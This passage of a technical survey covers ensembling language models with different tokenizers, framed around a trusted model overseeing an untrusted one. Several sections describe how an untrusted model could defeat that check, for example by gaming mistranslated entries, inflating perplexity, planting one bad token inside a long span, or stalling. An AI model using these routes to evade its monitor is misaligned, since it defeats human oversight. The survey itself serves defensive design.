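Using the best single model for each benchmark would have averaged 65.3, so only EVA kept up, and adding a third model made every method slightly worse. Zeng and colleagues tested DeePEn separately on three of the benchmarks, where it averaged 62.0 with two models, between GaC (61.3) and EVA (62.8). GaC beat UniTE, the reverse of what Yao and colleagues had found, and matching by spelling did not collapse on GSM8K. The ranking evidently depends considerably on the models and the setup. *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (2025) argues that aligning vocabularies inevitably introduces noise. Exact conversion has since exposed further failures of the union methods.

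### Why small errors matter more for oversight

Benchmark scores are a weak test of a translation between vocabularies. Huang and colleagues found that the models in their ensembles would choose the same token anyway at about 90 percent of steps, so a mapping error has few chances to change an answer. When Zeng and colleagues corrupted up to a fifth of the rows in the translation tables, scores fell by only 4.25 points on average.

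An oversight system depends on the remaining steps, where the models differ. A translation error at these steps can block harmless text by hiding the trusted model's support for it, or let harmful text through by creating false support. Xu and colleagues checked by hand how EVA translated the models' top tokens and judged about 95 percent of the matches correct. The mistakes included mapping "of" to "in" and an opening bracket to "H". The error rate was 0.7 percent on one set of factual questions but 7 percent on GSM8K. At the higher rate, a 200-token solution would contain about 14 wrong translations.

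Even these rates hold only if nobody is looking for the errors. A fixed table makes the same errors every time, so an untrusted model that learned them could steer its text towards words for which the table wrongly indicates approval. The operator would then have to worry about the table's worst entry, even if the table is accurate on average.

Zeng and colleagues noticed that a large gap between a token's translated probability and the average across models often indicates a bad match, so they reduce the weight of such tokens. In one case, the ensemble had written "epineph" and one model correctly continued with "rine", but the table mapped this to a space followed by "r". Reducing the token's weight suppressed the error. The method works well for accuracy, since corrupting the tables lowered accuracy by only 0.38 points when it was used.

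In an oversight system, however, a justified objection from the trusted model also produces a large gap. Suppose the two models have equal weight, and the untrusted model assigns probability 1 to a harmful token while the trusted model assigns probability 1 to a safe one. Plain averaging gives each token 0.5. Under the default setting, the remedy multiplies the translated model's probability for its token by about 0.37 and leaves the main model's unchanged. If the untrusted model is the main one, the harmful token's share rises to 73 percent.

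It is therefore safer to make the trusted model the main one. Zeng and colleagues point out that bad matches arise only when software translates the other model's tokens, so the main model's probabilities are unchanged. Suppose the ensemble writes only tokens from the trusted model's vocabulary, and a rule limits how far it can raise their probability above the trusted model's own. That limit has to hold for any output from the untrusted model, including a mistranslated one. The operator then loses some of the untrusted model's good suggestions to mapping errors, but those errors can't raise the trusted model's own probability for any token. The usual criteria for choosing the main model often lead to the opposite choice, because Huang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues both use the best-performing model, which in an oversight pair is normally the untrusted one.

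### Checking a mapping

Several signs suggest that a translation is going wrong:

- The output contains words with missing letters or stray spaces.
- The models show little overlap on routine text that both would write identically on their own.
- Disagreements cluster around names, numbers, brackets or non-Latin scripts.
- An average with equal weights changes noticeably when the operator swaps the main model.

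None of these proves that the mapping is at fault, since two different models can disagree even when the mapping is correct. The operator can rule out such disagreement by pairing a model with itself. The tokenizers are then identical, so the combined distribution should equal the original, and any difference comes from the method. This test would reveal a misapplied softmax, for example, but it doesn't measure how well the method matches tokens between different vocabularies.

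To test the translation between vocabularies, the operator needs a copy of the model with a different tokenizer. *TokAlign++* (2026) describes how to replace a model's vocabulary while preserving 98.2 percent of its abilities. Matching the tokens for Pythia, an open research model with 2.8 billion parameters, took less than two hours on a 128-core server, though the model then needs some further training. The copy and the original should agree almost everywhere, so frequent vetoes between them suggest that the translation is at fault. Because the copy is imperfect, the operator should first compare the probabilities that the two models give to complete passages, to see how much they differ without any translation.

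Self-pairing mainly reveals false vetoes. To find false approvals, the operator can take words that the trusted model should reject in a given context and compare each word's translated probability with the probability the trusted model gives the whole word, calculated exactly from its own tokens. UniTE would fail this test on "doctor" whenever the trusted model was about to write "donkey".

The test texts should resemble the intended use. According to *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), 14 to 25 percent of word boundaries in Chinese fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer, and the problem also affects German and program code. A mapping that passes tests on English prose may fail on these, and an untrusted model that can choose its language or variable names could choose the ones the mapping handles worst.

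## Converting models to a shared alphabet without changing their predictions

Token matching goes wrong because it compares tokens instead of the text they spell. All computer text consists of bytes, and there are only 256 possible bytes, so any two models can share that alphabet whatever their tokenizers. An operator who can calculate how likely each model is to write each byte next can compare the two lists of probabilities entry by entry.

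### The probability of a string

A model's token probabilities imply a probability for every string of bytes. If someone runs the model many times on one prompt, the share of outputs that start with "doc" approximates the model's probability for that beginning, regardless of which tokens the model used to write it.

One can also calculate this probability directly, by adding up the token sequences that lead to the string. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, prove the formula

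P(x) = Σ P(t), summed over all token sequences t that just cover x.

A token sequence t just covers x if its text begins with x but would fall short of x without its last token, which may run past the end of x. P(t) is the product of the sequence's next-token probabilities. P(x), the probability that the model's text begins with x, is the sum of P(t) over all sequences that just cover x. Each P(t) already includes every continuation of t, so the sum counts nothing twice. The probability that the next byte is a, given the text x so far, is P(xa) / P(x).

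Converting to bytes removes the false disagreement in the "doctor" example, where two models made the same predictions but appeared to disagree because only one had a token for the whole word. In bytes, both give "d" a probability of 0.6 and "n", for "nurse", 0.4. After "do", both give "c" a probability of 1. If the trusted model had predicted "donkey" instead of "doctor", it would give "n" a probability of 1 after "do", and the models would disagree at the third byte.

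The same formula makes the risk bound meaningful for models with different tokenizers. A complete response is a string, so the trusted model assigns it a probability regardless of how the untrusted model would split it into tokens.

### Which token sequences count

Vieira and colleagues count 36,608 token sequences that cover "Hello, worl" with no extra tokens in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the string, so adding up all their probabilities is infeasible for a long text. Most of the sequences contribute almost nothing to the total, and in this example the one that ends in the single token for "world" accounts for 98 percent of it.

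The probability is so concentrated because a tokenizer normally splits a given text in only one way. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list. A token sequence is valid if tokenizing its text gives back the same sequence. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a vocabulary of "c", "a", "t", "at" and "cat". The tokenizer splits "catt" into "cat" and "t", so the sequence "c", "at", "t" is invalid even though it spells the same string. Invalid sequences never appear in training, so an ideal model would give them zero probability, and a real one usually gives them very little.

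Leaving out the invalid sequences makes the sum short enough to compute. For any possible last token, the text before it has only one valid tokenization. Phan and colleagues therefore search from the end of the string. They take each token that could cover the last few bytes, tokenize the text before it, and check that the result is valid. The number of model runs is at most proportional to the length of the string. Extending the string by a byte takes one more run. The method keeps the sequences that already contain that byte and adds those that start a new token there.

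### Why the middle of a token causes errors

A shortcut avoids the sum, but it works only when the text so far ends where a token would naturally end, not in the middle of one. Software could tokenize the text, get the model's next-token distribution, and, for each byte, add up the probabilities of all tokens that start with it.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Llama 3.2 1B and the text "becau". The tokenizer splits the text into "bec" and "au", and the model then predicts "z" instead of the expected "se". The tokenizer has a single token for "because", so "bec" and "au" were never followed by "se" in training. The full sum avoids the error because it includes the sequence that ends with the token "because", which starts with "becau" and continues with "s".

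The shortcut fails too often to be useful. With OLMo 2 1B, an open research model, it predicted the next character of English text correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the method Hayase and colleagues propose. In an ensemble that used the shortcut, the trusted model would assign low probability to ordinary words halfway through them. CharED, a 2024 method that combines models character by character, conditions on tokens without correcting for this problem, and Phan and colleagues warn that it can encounter invalid sequences and even divide by zero.

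Token healing is a partial correction that removes the last token and lets the model write a new one starting with the same characters. This raised accuracy on the English text to 72 percent. It fails when the tokenizer has split a word in an unusual place before the last token. For example, Vieira and colleagues found that GPT-2 continues "Hello, worl" as "Hello, worlwide", and removing the last token does not fix this.

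*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) trains byte-level models using another conversion that takes little compute. The conversion calculates the probabilities for the first byte of each token exactly, by summing token probabilities over the whole vocabulary. For later bytes, it considers only the tokens that match the bytes so far, which leaves out what the model would write if it ended its token early and began another. An exact answer would require extra runs of the model, too many for long texts.

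### ByteSampler

Hayase and colleagues' method, ByteSampler, keeps all valid covering sequences in a tree. Near the start of the text there is only one possible tokenization, so the tree is a single trunk, and it branches only over the last few tokens. When a new byte arrives, ByteSampler updates the tree in three steps:

1. Wherever a branch ends just before the new byte, it adds every token that could validly come next.
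2. It deletes the branches that do not match the new byte.
3. It moves any token that is no longer in doubt from the branches to the trunk.

With byte-pair encoding, a sequence is valid if every pair of neighbouring tokens is valid, so ByteSampler only has to check each new token against the one before it. To get the next-byte distribution, it groups the ends of the branches by the byte that would follow and adds up the probabilities in each group.

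Hayase and colleagues measured how many tokens a model must process to find the probability of a 100-character string. They averaged over 10,000 random excerpts from OLMo 2's training text, and about 80 percent of the excerpts ended in the middle of a word.

| Method | Tokens the model processes |
|---|---|
| Plain scoring of one tokenization (not exact) | 23.51 |
| ByteSampler | 24.24 |
| An earlier exact method, with caching | 25.61 |
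| The same method without caching | 72.99 |
| Listing every covering sequence | about 2 × 10³⁰ |

When the model writes text instead of scoring it, ByteSampler adds an overhead of 0.72 tokens at every byte. Over 100 characters, this could add up to about 72 tokens to the 23.5 that the model would process anyway, bringing the total computation to about four times as much. The model also has to generate the bytes one after another, which takes four or five steps per English token.

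Actual speed depends heavily on the software. When Altıntaş and colleagues ran the code Phan's group had published, it took several hours to process 40 examples that normally take a few minutes. The code also relied on one kind of tokenizer and on spaces between words, so it would have needed extensive changes for Chinese and Farsi.

ByteSampler requires byte-pair encoding too, because its check of neighbouring pairs does not work for some other types of tokenizer. Even byte-pair tokenizers differ in how they first divide text at spaces and contractions, so Hayase and colleagues wrote separate code for the common rules. They also had to rearrange the list of joins in Llama 3's tokenizer, which has entries out of order and includes tokens that the tokenizer can never produce. Control markers, such as the one that separates speakers in a conversation, have no spelling in bytes, so ByteSampler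 adds them to the 256 bytes as extra options. It matches the markers for the beginning and end of a text automatically, but someone has to specify which of the other markers correspond. An operator should check these details especially on the trusted model, since a mistake there changes the probabilities that the oversight depends on.

### What byte-level ensembles achieved

Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte probabilities of Qwen3 1.7B, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.2 1B and tested the ensemble on seven tasks. It beat the best single model on five of them. It answered 34.7 percent of Jeopardy questions correctly, compared with 32.7 percent for the best single model. On TriviaQA, another set of general-knowledge questions, and on SQuAD, which asks about short passages, it came within a percentage point of the best single model.

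Phan and colleagues combined the best two of three models on each of several benchmarks, mostly using models of about 7 billion parameters. The ensemble scored 65.4 percent on MMLU, compared with 63.4 for its better member, and 42.1 percent on a set of programming problems, compared with 38.4. But it did worse than its better member on grade-school mathematics, where the two models scored 61.5 and 39.0 percent alone. The two models in an oversight pair normally have a similar gap in ability, so equal weights may be a poor choice even when the conversion is exact.

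A second experiment comes closer to having a small model steer a large one. In proxy-tuning, software measures how instruction training changed a small model's scores and adds the same change to the scores of a large model without that training:

large model's new score = large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned).

The scores are the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities. Hayase and colleagues took the change from OLMo 2 1B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different tokenizer.

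| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | OLMo 2 1B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B with the added change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The large model gained the effects of the small model's training and kept its own greater knowledge. However, the method can influence the output but not control it, because it sets no limit on the final probabilities. If the large model gives a harmful byte a high enough score, that score can outweigh any correction from the small models.

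### Reducing both models to the tokens they share

Bytes are the smallest unit that all models have in common, but many pairs of models also share much longer tokens. Phan and colleagues suggested using all the tokens that the models' vocabularies share, so that each step would produce more text. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They imagine the model writing with its own tokens and a second tokenizer then splitting each token into pieces from the smaller vocabulary. Splitting the tokens doesn't change the text, so the model with the smaller vocabulary assigns every text the same probability as the original does.

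Their example uses a binary alphabet. The model has four tokens, and the aim is to do without the last one:

| Token | Original probability | Reduced probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 00 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 001 | 0.3 | (removed) |

The second tokenizer splits 001 into 00 and 1, so its 0.3 moves to 00, which rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The next-token distribution after 00 depends on where that 0.8 came from. For the 0.5 originally on 00, the model continues with 0 in 60 percent of cases, which gives 0.3. It continues with 00 or 001 in the other 40 percent, and both now begin with 00, which gives 0.2. It never continues with 1, because its own tokenizer would have written 001 as one token. The 0.3 that came from 001 must continue with 1. Dividing by 0.8 gives the next-token distribution after 00: 0.375 for 0, 0.375 for 1 and 0.25 for 00.

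The original model starts a text with 000 exactly when its first token is 00, so the probability is 0.5. The reduced model gives the same probability, 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Deleting the token 001 and rescaling the others would prevent the model from ever writing a text that begins with 001, which it originally did 30 percent of the time.

Chijiwa and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B, whose vocabularies have 151,665 and 131,072 tokens and share 63,552. They combined the models both by averaging their probabilities and by multiplying them (a product of experts), and compared the shared vocabulary with bytes and with GaC's merged vocabulary. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. MATH contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K, ACPBench tests reasoning about plans, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

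| System | GSM8K | MATH | ACPBench | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B alone | 71.3 | 27.9 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| Falcon3-7B alone | 76.7 | 26.1 | 36.3 | 42.7 |
| Product, merged vocabulary | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 1.9 |
| Product, bytes | 82.5 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Product, shared vocabulary | 81.1 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 42.0 |
| Average, merged vocabulary | 80.7 | 30.9 | 25.7 | 42.7 |
| Average, bytes | 82.0 | 30.4 | 36.4 | 42.2 |
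| Average, shared vocabulary | 81.9 | 31.6 | 36.7 | 42.6 |

The merged vocabulary performed very poorly when the researchers multiplied the probabilities, as the "doctor" example would suggest. When they averaged the probabilities, it did about as well as the exact methods, except on ACPBench, where it scored more than ten points lower. This matters for oversight because a rule that lets the trusted model suppress text behaves more like a product than an average. An operator who tested a merged vocabulary only with averages could easily miss the problem.

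The shared vocabulary was about as accurate as bytes and about twice as fast, at 33.5 bytes per second compared with 17.0. At those speeds, a 2,000-character answer would take about one minute instead of two. The speedup depends on how many tokens the models' vocabularies have in common. Qwen2.5 contains nearly all of OLMo 2's 100,278 tokens, but pairs such as Gemma and Qwen share few, so their shared vocabulary would have shorter tokens and run at closer to the speed of bytes. Faithful conversion also doesn't guarantee that an ensemble will beat its best member. OLMo 2 13B and Falcon3-7B together scored 69.4 percent on GSM8K with the shared vocabulary and 72.2 percent with bytes, while Falcon alone scored 76.7 percent.

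### Retraining a model onto another tokenizer

Both conversions must be run again for every response. An organisation that expects to use the same pair for a long time could instead retrain one model to use different units. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*. They first train a byte-level model to match the internal representations of the original, then train it to generate text in bytes. The resulting models kept most of the originals' performance after about 125 billion bytes of training, whereas byte-level models trained from scratch usually need trillions.

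For oversight, it makes more sense to give the trusted model the untrusted model's tokenizer. The trusted model is usually smaller, so retraining it takes less compute, and once the two models share a tokenizer they can work one full token at a time. He and colleagues got the same benefit by training TinyComma with Llama's tokenizer from the start. But retraining produces a new model with somewhat different probabilities, and Hayase and colleagues expect some distortion from any such transfer. The operator would have to establish again that the model is harmless, and any guarantee would apply to the retrained model, not the original.

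### Where exact methods become approximate

Most practical versions of these conversions save time by ignoring unlikely possibilities. Vieira and colleagues use a beam, which keeps only a fixed number of the most probable token sequences at each step. In their tests, the error mostly stopped falling once the beam held about eight sequences. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) uses a beam and also drops sequences that fall below a threshold. Chijiwa and colleagues consider only the 300 most likely next tokens.

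These shortcuts barely affect predictions on typical text, but a guarantee depends on their accuracy on improbable text. Vieira and colleagues average the error over ordinary encyclopedia articles and measure it against the result from a larger beam, not the exact answer. Their test therefore gives little evidence about the error on a harmful response to which the trusted model assigns a probability of one in a million.

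The cut-off can raise a model's score while changing its behaviour. When Chijiwa and colleagues sampled answers at random from Falcon3-7B, it solved 47.5 percent of the GSM8K problems. After they converted it to bytes and kept only the most likely token at each step, it solved 78.1 percent, because the cut-off had removed most of the randomness. With the 1,250 most likely tokens, it solved 47.6 percent. An operator who chose between the conversions by accuracy would have picked the one that distorts the model most.

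*Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) generalises the conversion to units such as words and amino acids. It also explains that pruning can only make the calculated probability of a beginning too low, because every sequence that remains does lead to the string. If a rule limits the ensemble's probability for the whole response to R times this calculated value, the bound also holds for the true value, and the only drawback is that the rule blocks some text it should have allowed.

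A next-byte probability is a ratio of two such sums, however, and can be too high. Suppose each pruning step discards at most a fraction ε of the remaining probability, and the software rescales the rest to sum to one. Over n bytes, the converted model can overstate the trusted model's probability for a response by a factor of up to

1 / (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.001, a 2,000-byte response could appear about 7.4 times as likely as it really is, so an intended limit of R = 5 would in the worst case be a limit of 37. If ε is 0.00001, the factor is 1.02. A fixed beam size doesn't limit how much probability is discarded, but the software can keep a running total and stop if it gets too large.

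Invalid sequences cause a similar uncertainty. Phan and colleagues set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest, and prove that this can't make the model a worse predictor of properly tokenized text. The proof concerns average prediction, so it does not show that the model's risk stays the same. Exact methods also differ in which invalid sequences they exclude. Vieira and colleagues' formula includes them all, Phan and colleagues allow them only at the last pair of tokens, and ByteSampler excludes them throughout. Hayase and colleagues expect little practical difference, but note that studies have reached opposite conclusions about how much probability these sequences hold. Vieira and colleagues found a non-negligible amount in all four models they tested.

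ByteSampler reproduces a model exactly only if the model samples in proportion to its unmodified probabilities. Many operators always take the most likely token, or adjust the probabilities to favour likely tokens, and neither practice has the same effect on bytes as on tokens. Even in the binary example, always taking the most likely token makes the original model write 000, while the reduced model gives 0 and 1 equal probability after 00 and may write 001. If an operator measured the trusted model's risk under one of these settings, the measurement does not apply to the converted model.

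The simplest way to avoid these ambiguities is to treat the converted model, including its pruning and handling of invalid sequences, as the trusted model. The bound then holds exactly relative to that model, and the operator can measure the model's risk by letting it write responses alone. For harms too rare to show up in such tests, the operator still has to rely on the original model's record and on a calculated limit on how much the conversion could have raised their probability.

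## Comparing words or longer spans, and the cost in time

Exact conversion to bytes makes two models comparable, but it takes several steps for each English token. It takes less computation to leave each model's tokens as they are and compare the models only where both have finished the same piece of text, such as a word or several words. A longer piece gives the trusted model more to read before judging it, but also delays the text longer.

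### Tokens that spell the same text

In *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies*, Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues (2025) look for a pair of tokens, one from each model, that fit the same text. Two tokens fit the same text if one is the beginning of the other, as "do" is of "doctor" but not of "nurse".

A 128,000-token vocabulary and a 32,000-token vocabulary form about four billion possible token pairs, too many to check at every step. The method ranks each model's tokens by probability and starts with the two top tokens. If they disagree, it tries the next-best pairs in order of combined score until it finds a pair that agrees. When one token is longer, the model that produced it pauses until the other model's text reaches the same point.

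If the untrusted model picks "doctor" and the trusted model picks "do", the pair agrees and the text becomes "doctor". The trusted model must then produce "ctor" even if it was about to write "donkey". Wicks and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts (here five), so a candidate that turns out to be improbable can still lose to another. A system that keeps only one candidate can't undo the choice. For oversight, such a system should release a word only after the trusted model has produced all of it and the software has checked the whole word's probability.

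The tests were on translation, where good models agree early because a sentence has relatively few acceptable translations. Combining Llama 3.1 8B with Tower, a model tuned for translation, raised the BLEU score for English to German by 1.4 points over the better of the two. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. A weak model can lower the combined score, which matters for an oversight pair. The translation model NLLB scored 26.8 on English to Czech alone, but only 24.0 when combined with Tower, which scored 14.1.

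In one example that comes close to oversight, three models each mishandled the noisy input "lfg $sqqq". One translation model added a string of repeated symbols, another repeated the letter q, and Llama replied in German that the text seemed to be missing. Every pairing of these models correctly returned the input unchanged. Wicks and colleagues suggest that a small guide model might restrain a larger one's bad tendencies in this way. But these models failed by accident and in different ways, so none of them reinforced another's error.

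A hostile model could also slow the search by filling the top of its ranking with tokens inconsistent with anything the trusted model is likely to write. The operator would need to limit the number of pairs the software tries and let the trusted model write the next piece when the software reaches that limit.

### Whole words

*Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* (2025) compares model outputs only after each model has completed a unit, which is a word, number or punctuation mark. If a model's next token is only part of a word, the model continues until the word is complete, and the word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

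If a model gives "do" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "ctor" a probability of 1, the probability of "doctor" is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the likely word is "donkey" instead, the probability of "ctor" after "do" is close to zero, and so is the product. The extra work is small because the three models in the study have a single token for 89 to 92 percent of 5,000 common English words.

Each model contributes its five most probable words, and the system writes the word with the highest average probability. An ensemble of Qwen2 7B, Llama 3 8B and GLM-4 9B scored 85.1 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 82.3 for the best single model. On a set of programming problems, the score rose from 79.9 to 81.1.

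The product can overstate the probability of a short word. Suppose a model gives the token "care" a probability of 0.3 and continues it with "ful" half the time. The model writes the word "care" with a probability of 0.15, but the product is 0.3 because it leaves out the probability that the word ends there. An operator can correct this by multiplying the product by the total probability of all next tokens that begin a new word.

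The five-word list is also too short for a veto. If the untrusted model's chosen word is the sixth most probable for the trusted model, the method treats that word's probability as practically zero. Having the trusted model score the untrusted model's candidates directly is safer.

Before averaging, the method compares the models' distributions and drops those that lie far from the others, on the principle that wrong answers vary more than right ones. With two models this has no effect, because the method keeps both whether or not they are close. But if an operator ran one trusted model with two similar untrusted ones, the filter could discard the trusted model exactly when it disagreed with the other two. Most of the method's failures occurred at key numbers or answer options where the models differed widely and one of them gave a wrong answer very high confidence, which an untrusted model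 can do at any time.

Even the end of a word is not always a safe place to stop, because a tokenizer may join the word to what follows. *Are you going to finish that?* measured how well models continue a text that ends with a complete word but in the middle of a token. On German, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 88 to 27 percent. ByteSampler, the byte-level method, raised it to 100 percent with little extra computation. A system that works in whole words may therefore still need a conversion at word boundaries for German, Chinese or program code.

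### Choosing among longer spans

Methods that compare longer spans mostly follow the same three steps, according to Chen and colleagues. Each model proposes a span, all the models score every proposal, and the system keeps the one with the best combined score. The score is usually perplexity, which for a span of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities a model gives to the successive tokens. It equals 1 if the model was certain of every token and 10 if it gave each a probability of one in ten.

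In *Cool-Fusion*, a span ends at the first point where every model's tokenizer has a boundary. In one example, Llama 3 proposes continuing the text "LLMs are" with "not", and Phi-3, a smaller Microsoft model, proposes "trained". The average perplexity across the two models is about 16 for "not" and 152 for "trained", so the system writes "not" and both models continue from there.

Llama 3 alone solved 69.1 percent of the GSM8K problems, and combining it with Phi-3 and GLM-4 in this way raised that by 8 percent, to about 75 percent. Letting each model write a complete answer and then choosing the one with the lowest average perplexity solved about 78 percent. Using both methods together solved about 81 percent. Some of the gain in accuracy therefore comes from comparing complete answers, which a real-time system can't wait for.

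*Hit the Sweet Spot! Span-Level Ensemble for Large Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SweetSpan, a method that fixes the number of words in each span. For each task, the paper tests SweetSpan with the best four of seven models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and compares it with EVA, which translates between vocabularies. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and the extra time for each token.

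| Method | GSM8K | Python problems | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 33.5 | 32.5 | – |
| EVA, every token | 41.3 | 23.9 | 78 ms |
| SweetSpan, 1 word | 45.2 | 38.2 | 51 ms |
| SweetSpan, 4 words | 45.7 | 34.7 | 13 ms |
| SweetSpan, 16 words | 46.3 | 34.4 | 5 ms |
| SweetSpan, 32 words | 45.4 | 34.4 | 8 ms |

Short spans worked best for code because two words were often enough to reveal a syntax error. In a mathematics problem about eggs, "She eats" and "She bakes" revealed little, while eight words showed how each line of reasoning would continue. Xu and colleagues recommend four words for an unfamiliar task.

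*SpecFuse* (2024) combined several models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by choosing the next segment, and raised average scores for overlap with reference answers by more than 3 points. In *AdaFuse* (2026), Cui, Wei and colleagues argue that fixed units are too inflexible and let the length of each span vary with the models' confidence. An overseer who adopted this method would have to ignore the untrusted model's confidence, because that model could otherwise lengthen its spans and face fewer checks.

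### Why average perplexity is a poor safeguard

If two models choose between spans by averaging their perplexities, the untrusted model can control the choice. Suppose the trusted model gives a harmful span a perplexity of 200 and a safe one a perplexity of 2, while the untrusted model gives them 1 and 1,000. The averages are 100.5 and 501, so the harmful span is selected because its average is lower. Perplexity has no upper limit, so the untrusted model can get any span rejected by giving it a high enough perplexity.

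SweetSpan filters out unreasonable perplexity scores. If the highest perplexity for a span is more than ten times the lowest, it drops both. With two good and two poor models, this raised the result on the Python problems from 24.6 to 35.5 percent. With only two models, though, the filter would leave no perplexities to compare. In a larger group, it might discard a high perplexity from the trusted model that correctly indicates a problem with the span.

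For oversight, the untrusted model can propose the span, but only the trusted model's probabilities, or a limit set by them, should determine whether it is accepted. In all the tests above, every member votes, so they measure a different setup.

### Short or long spans for oversight

A longer span gives the trusted model more context. A command to delete files looks ordinary until the folder name appears, and a line of code may be wrong only because of the condition at its end. A trusted model that compares single words has already accepted the first half of such a command when the second half arrives. It can still reject the last word, but it can't withdraw the earlier ones if the system has released them.

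Longer spans also make it easier to hide a single bad word among good ones. Suppose the trusted model gives nine tokens in a ten-token span a probability of 0.9 and one planted token 0.001. The span's perplexity is about 2.19. A span with no planted token, in which every token has a probability of 0.45, has a perplexity of about 2.22, so the span with the planted token scores slightly better. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't help, since the products are also nearly equal (about 0.0004 and 0.0003). Checked on its own, the planted token would have a perplexity of 1,000. The trusted model computes all ten probabilities anyway, so the software can check the lowest one as well as the score for the whole span.

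Rejecting a long span also discards its good words along with the bad one. When the system compares single tokens, it can move probability to another token instead. If each model proposes one span, the system has to choose one in full, and the trusted model's version may be much less useful.

The system has to hold a span back until the trusted model has scored it. A person reading the answer may barely notice a quarter-second delay, but many systems also let a model call tools by writing a short command that other software runs. Ten tokens can hold a complete command, such as one that sends a message or deletes a folder. If the software that runs commands reads the untrusted model's draft, the command may take effect before the trusted model has judged it, so that software should receive only released text. Ending a span just before the marker that completes a tool call also makes sense,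 because the trusted model can then judge the whole command before it can run.

An operator could reasonably use short spans for code and commands and somewhat longer ones for ordinary prose, checking every word in each span. The evidence for this comes from accuracy tests with honest models, so the operator would have to confirm it on planted errors.

### Where the time goes

Every method needs a forward pass, or one run over new text, from each model. If the models run on separate processors, a comparison at every token takes about as long as the slower model's pass. Span methods add a second stage, because the models can score a span only after one of them has written it. Scoring is much faster than writing, since a model can read all the tokens of a finished span in a single pass.

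Each change to the text also requires new tokenization. Some tokenizers can't handle a new piece without the text before it. Llama 2's tokenizer decodes the same token as "If" with or without a leading space, depending on its position. *Cool-Fusion* includes only the previous four words instead of processing the whole text again, which keeps the amount of work constant as the text grows. It still ran about six times slower than a single model, mainly because of frequent tokenizer calls and communication between the models.

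The largest avoidable delay comes from losing the cache. A model normally stores its intermediate results for the text it has read, so it only has to process the newest token. Without this cache, writing 200 tokens would mean processing 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 tokens, in addition to reading the prompt 200 times. An ensemble invalidates part of the cache whenever it replaces a token a model has already processed, or when a new letter changes how the tokenizer splits the previous word. Yun and colleagues report that earlier ensemble methods typically left cache management to future work. They delete the last few entries after each combined step and recompute only those.

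Reported speeds depend heavily on the software. Xu and colleagues found SweetSpan faster than EVA at every span length. But in the tests for *AdaFuse*, SweetSpan was substantially slower than both AdaFuse and UniTE, a method that combines the models at every token. AdaFuse took about as long as UniTE.

### Which probabilities the operator needs

An ensemble needs its members' probabilities, so the operator usually has to load all the models locally, which *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units* lists as a limitation. Commercial interfaces often withhold the full distribution. Getting only the few most likely tokens at each step may be enough for UniTE's short lists, but not for an exact conversion to bytes, which also needs the probabilities of the remaining tokens in the vocabulary.

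Span methods need less access to the untrusted model if only the trusted model does the scoring. The operator runs the trusted model locally, requests the next few words from the remote untrusted model, and accepts or rejects them. The remote model's interface must be able to continue a partly written answer, and each request adds network delay. The operator also loses the overlap between the models and can't see how much probability the untrusted model assigned to the words it sent.

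Full access to the trusted model matters more. To limit the ensemble's risk relative to the trusted model, the system needs the trusted model's probability for any text it releases, however improbable. A short list of likely tokens would omit the improbable text that the limit is meant to cover.

### A latency example

Consider an answer of 200 English tokens. The following times are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic:

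- A token is four bytes on average, so the answer has 800 bytes.
- The untrusted model takes 25 ms per step and the trusted model 10 ms, and they run at the same time.
- The trusted model can read ten finished tokens in one pass of 15 ms.
- Each comparison adds 5 ms for communication, tokenization and repairs to the cache.
- At the byte level, both models need a full step for each byte.

The untrusted model alone would take 5 seconds to write 200 tokens at 25 ms each. For spans, it writes ten tokens in 250 ms before the trusted model scores them.

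| Unit of comparison | Comparisons | Time for each | Total | Delay before the first text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte | 800 | 30 ms | 24.0 s | 30 ms |
| Token | 200 | 30 ms | 6.0 s | 30 ms |
| Ten-token span | 20 | 270 ms | 5.4 s | 270 ms |

Checking spans is fastest only if the trusted model accepts most of them. After each rejection, the untrusted model has to write the span again, so if the trusted model rejects a share r of all attempts, the average total is 5.4 / (1 − r) seconds. This is 6 seconds at r = 0.1, the same as checking every token, and 10.8 seconds at r = 0.5. An untrusted model that kept proposing unacceptable spans could delay the answer indefinitely, so the trusted model should take over after a fixed number of attempts.

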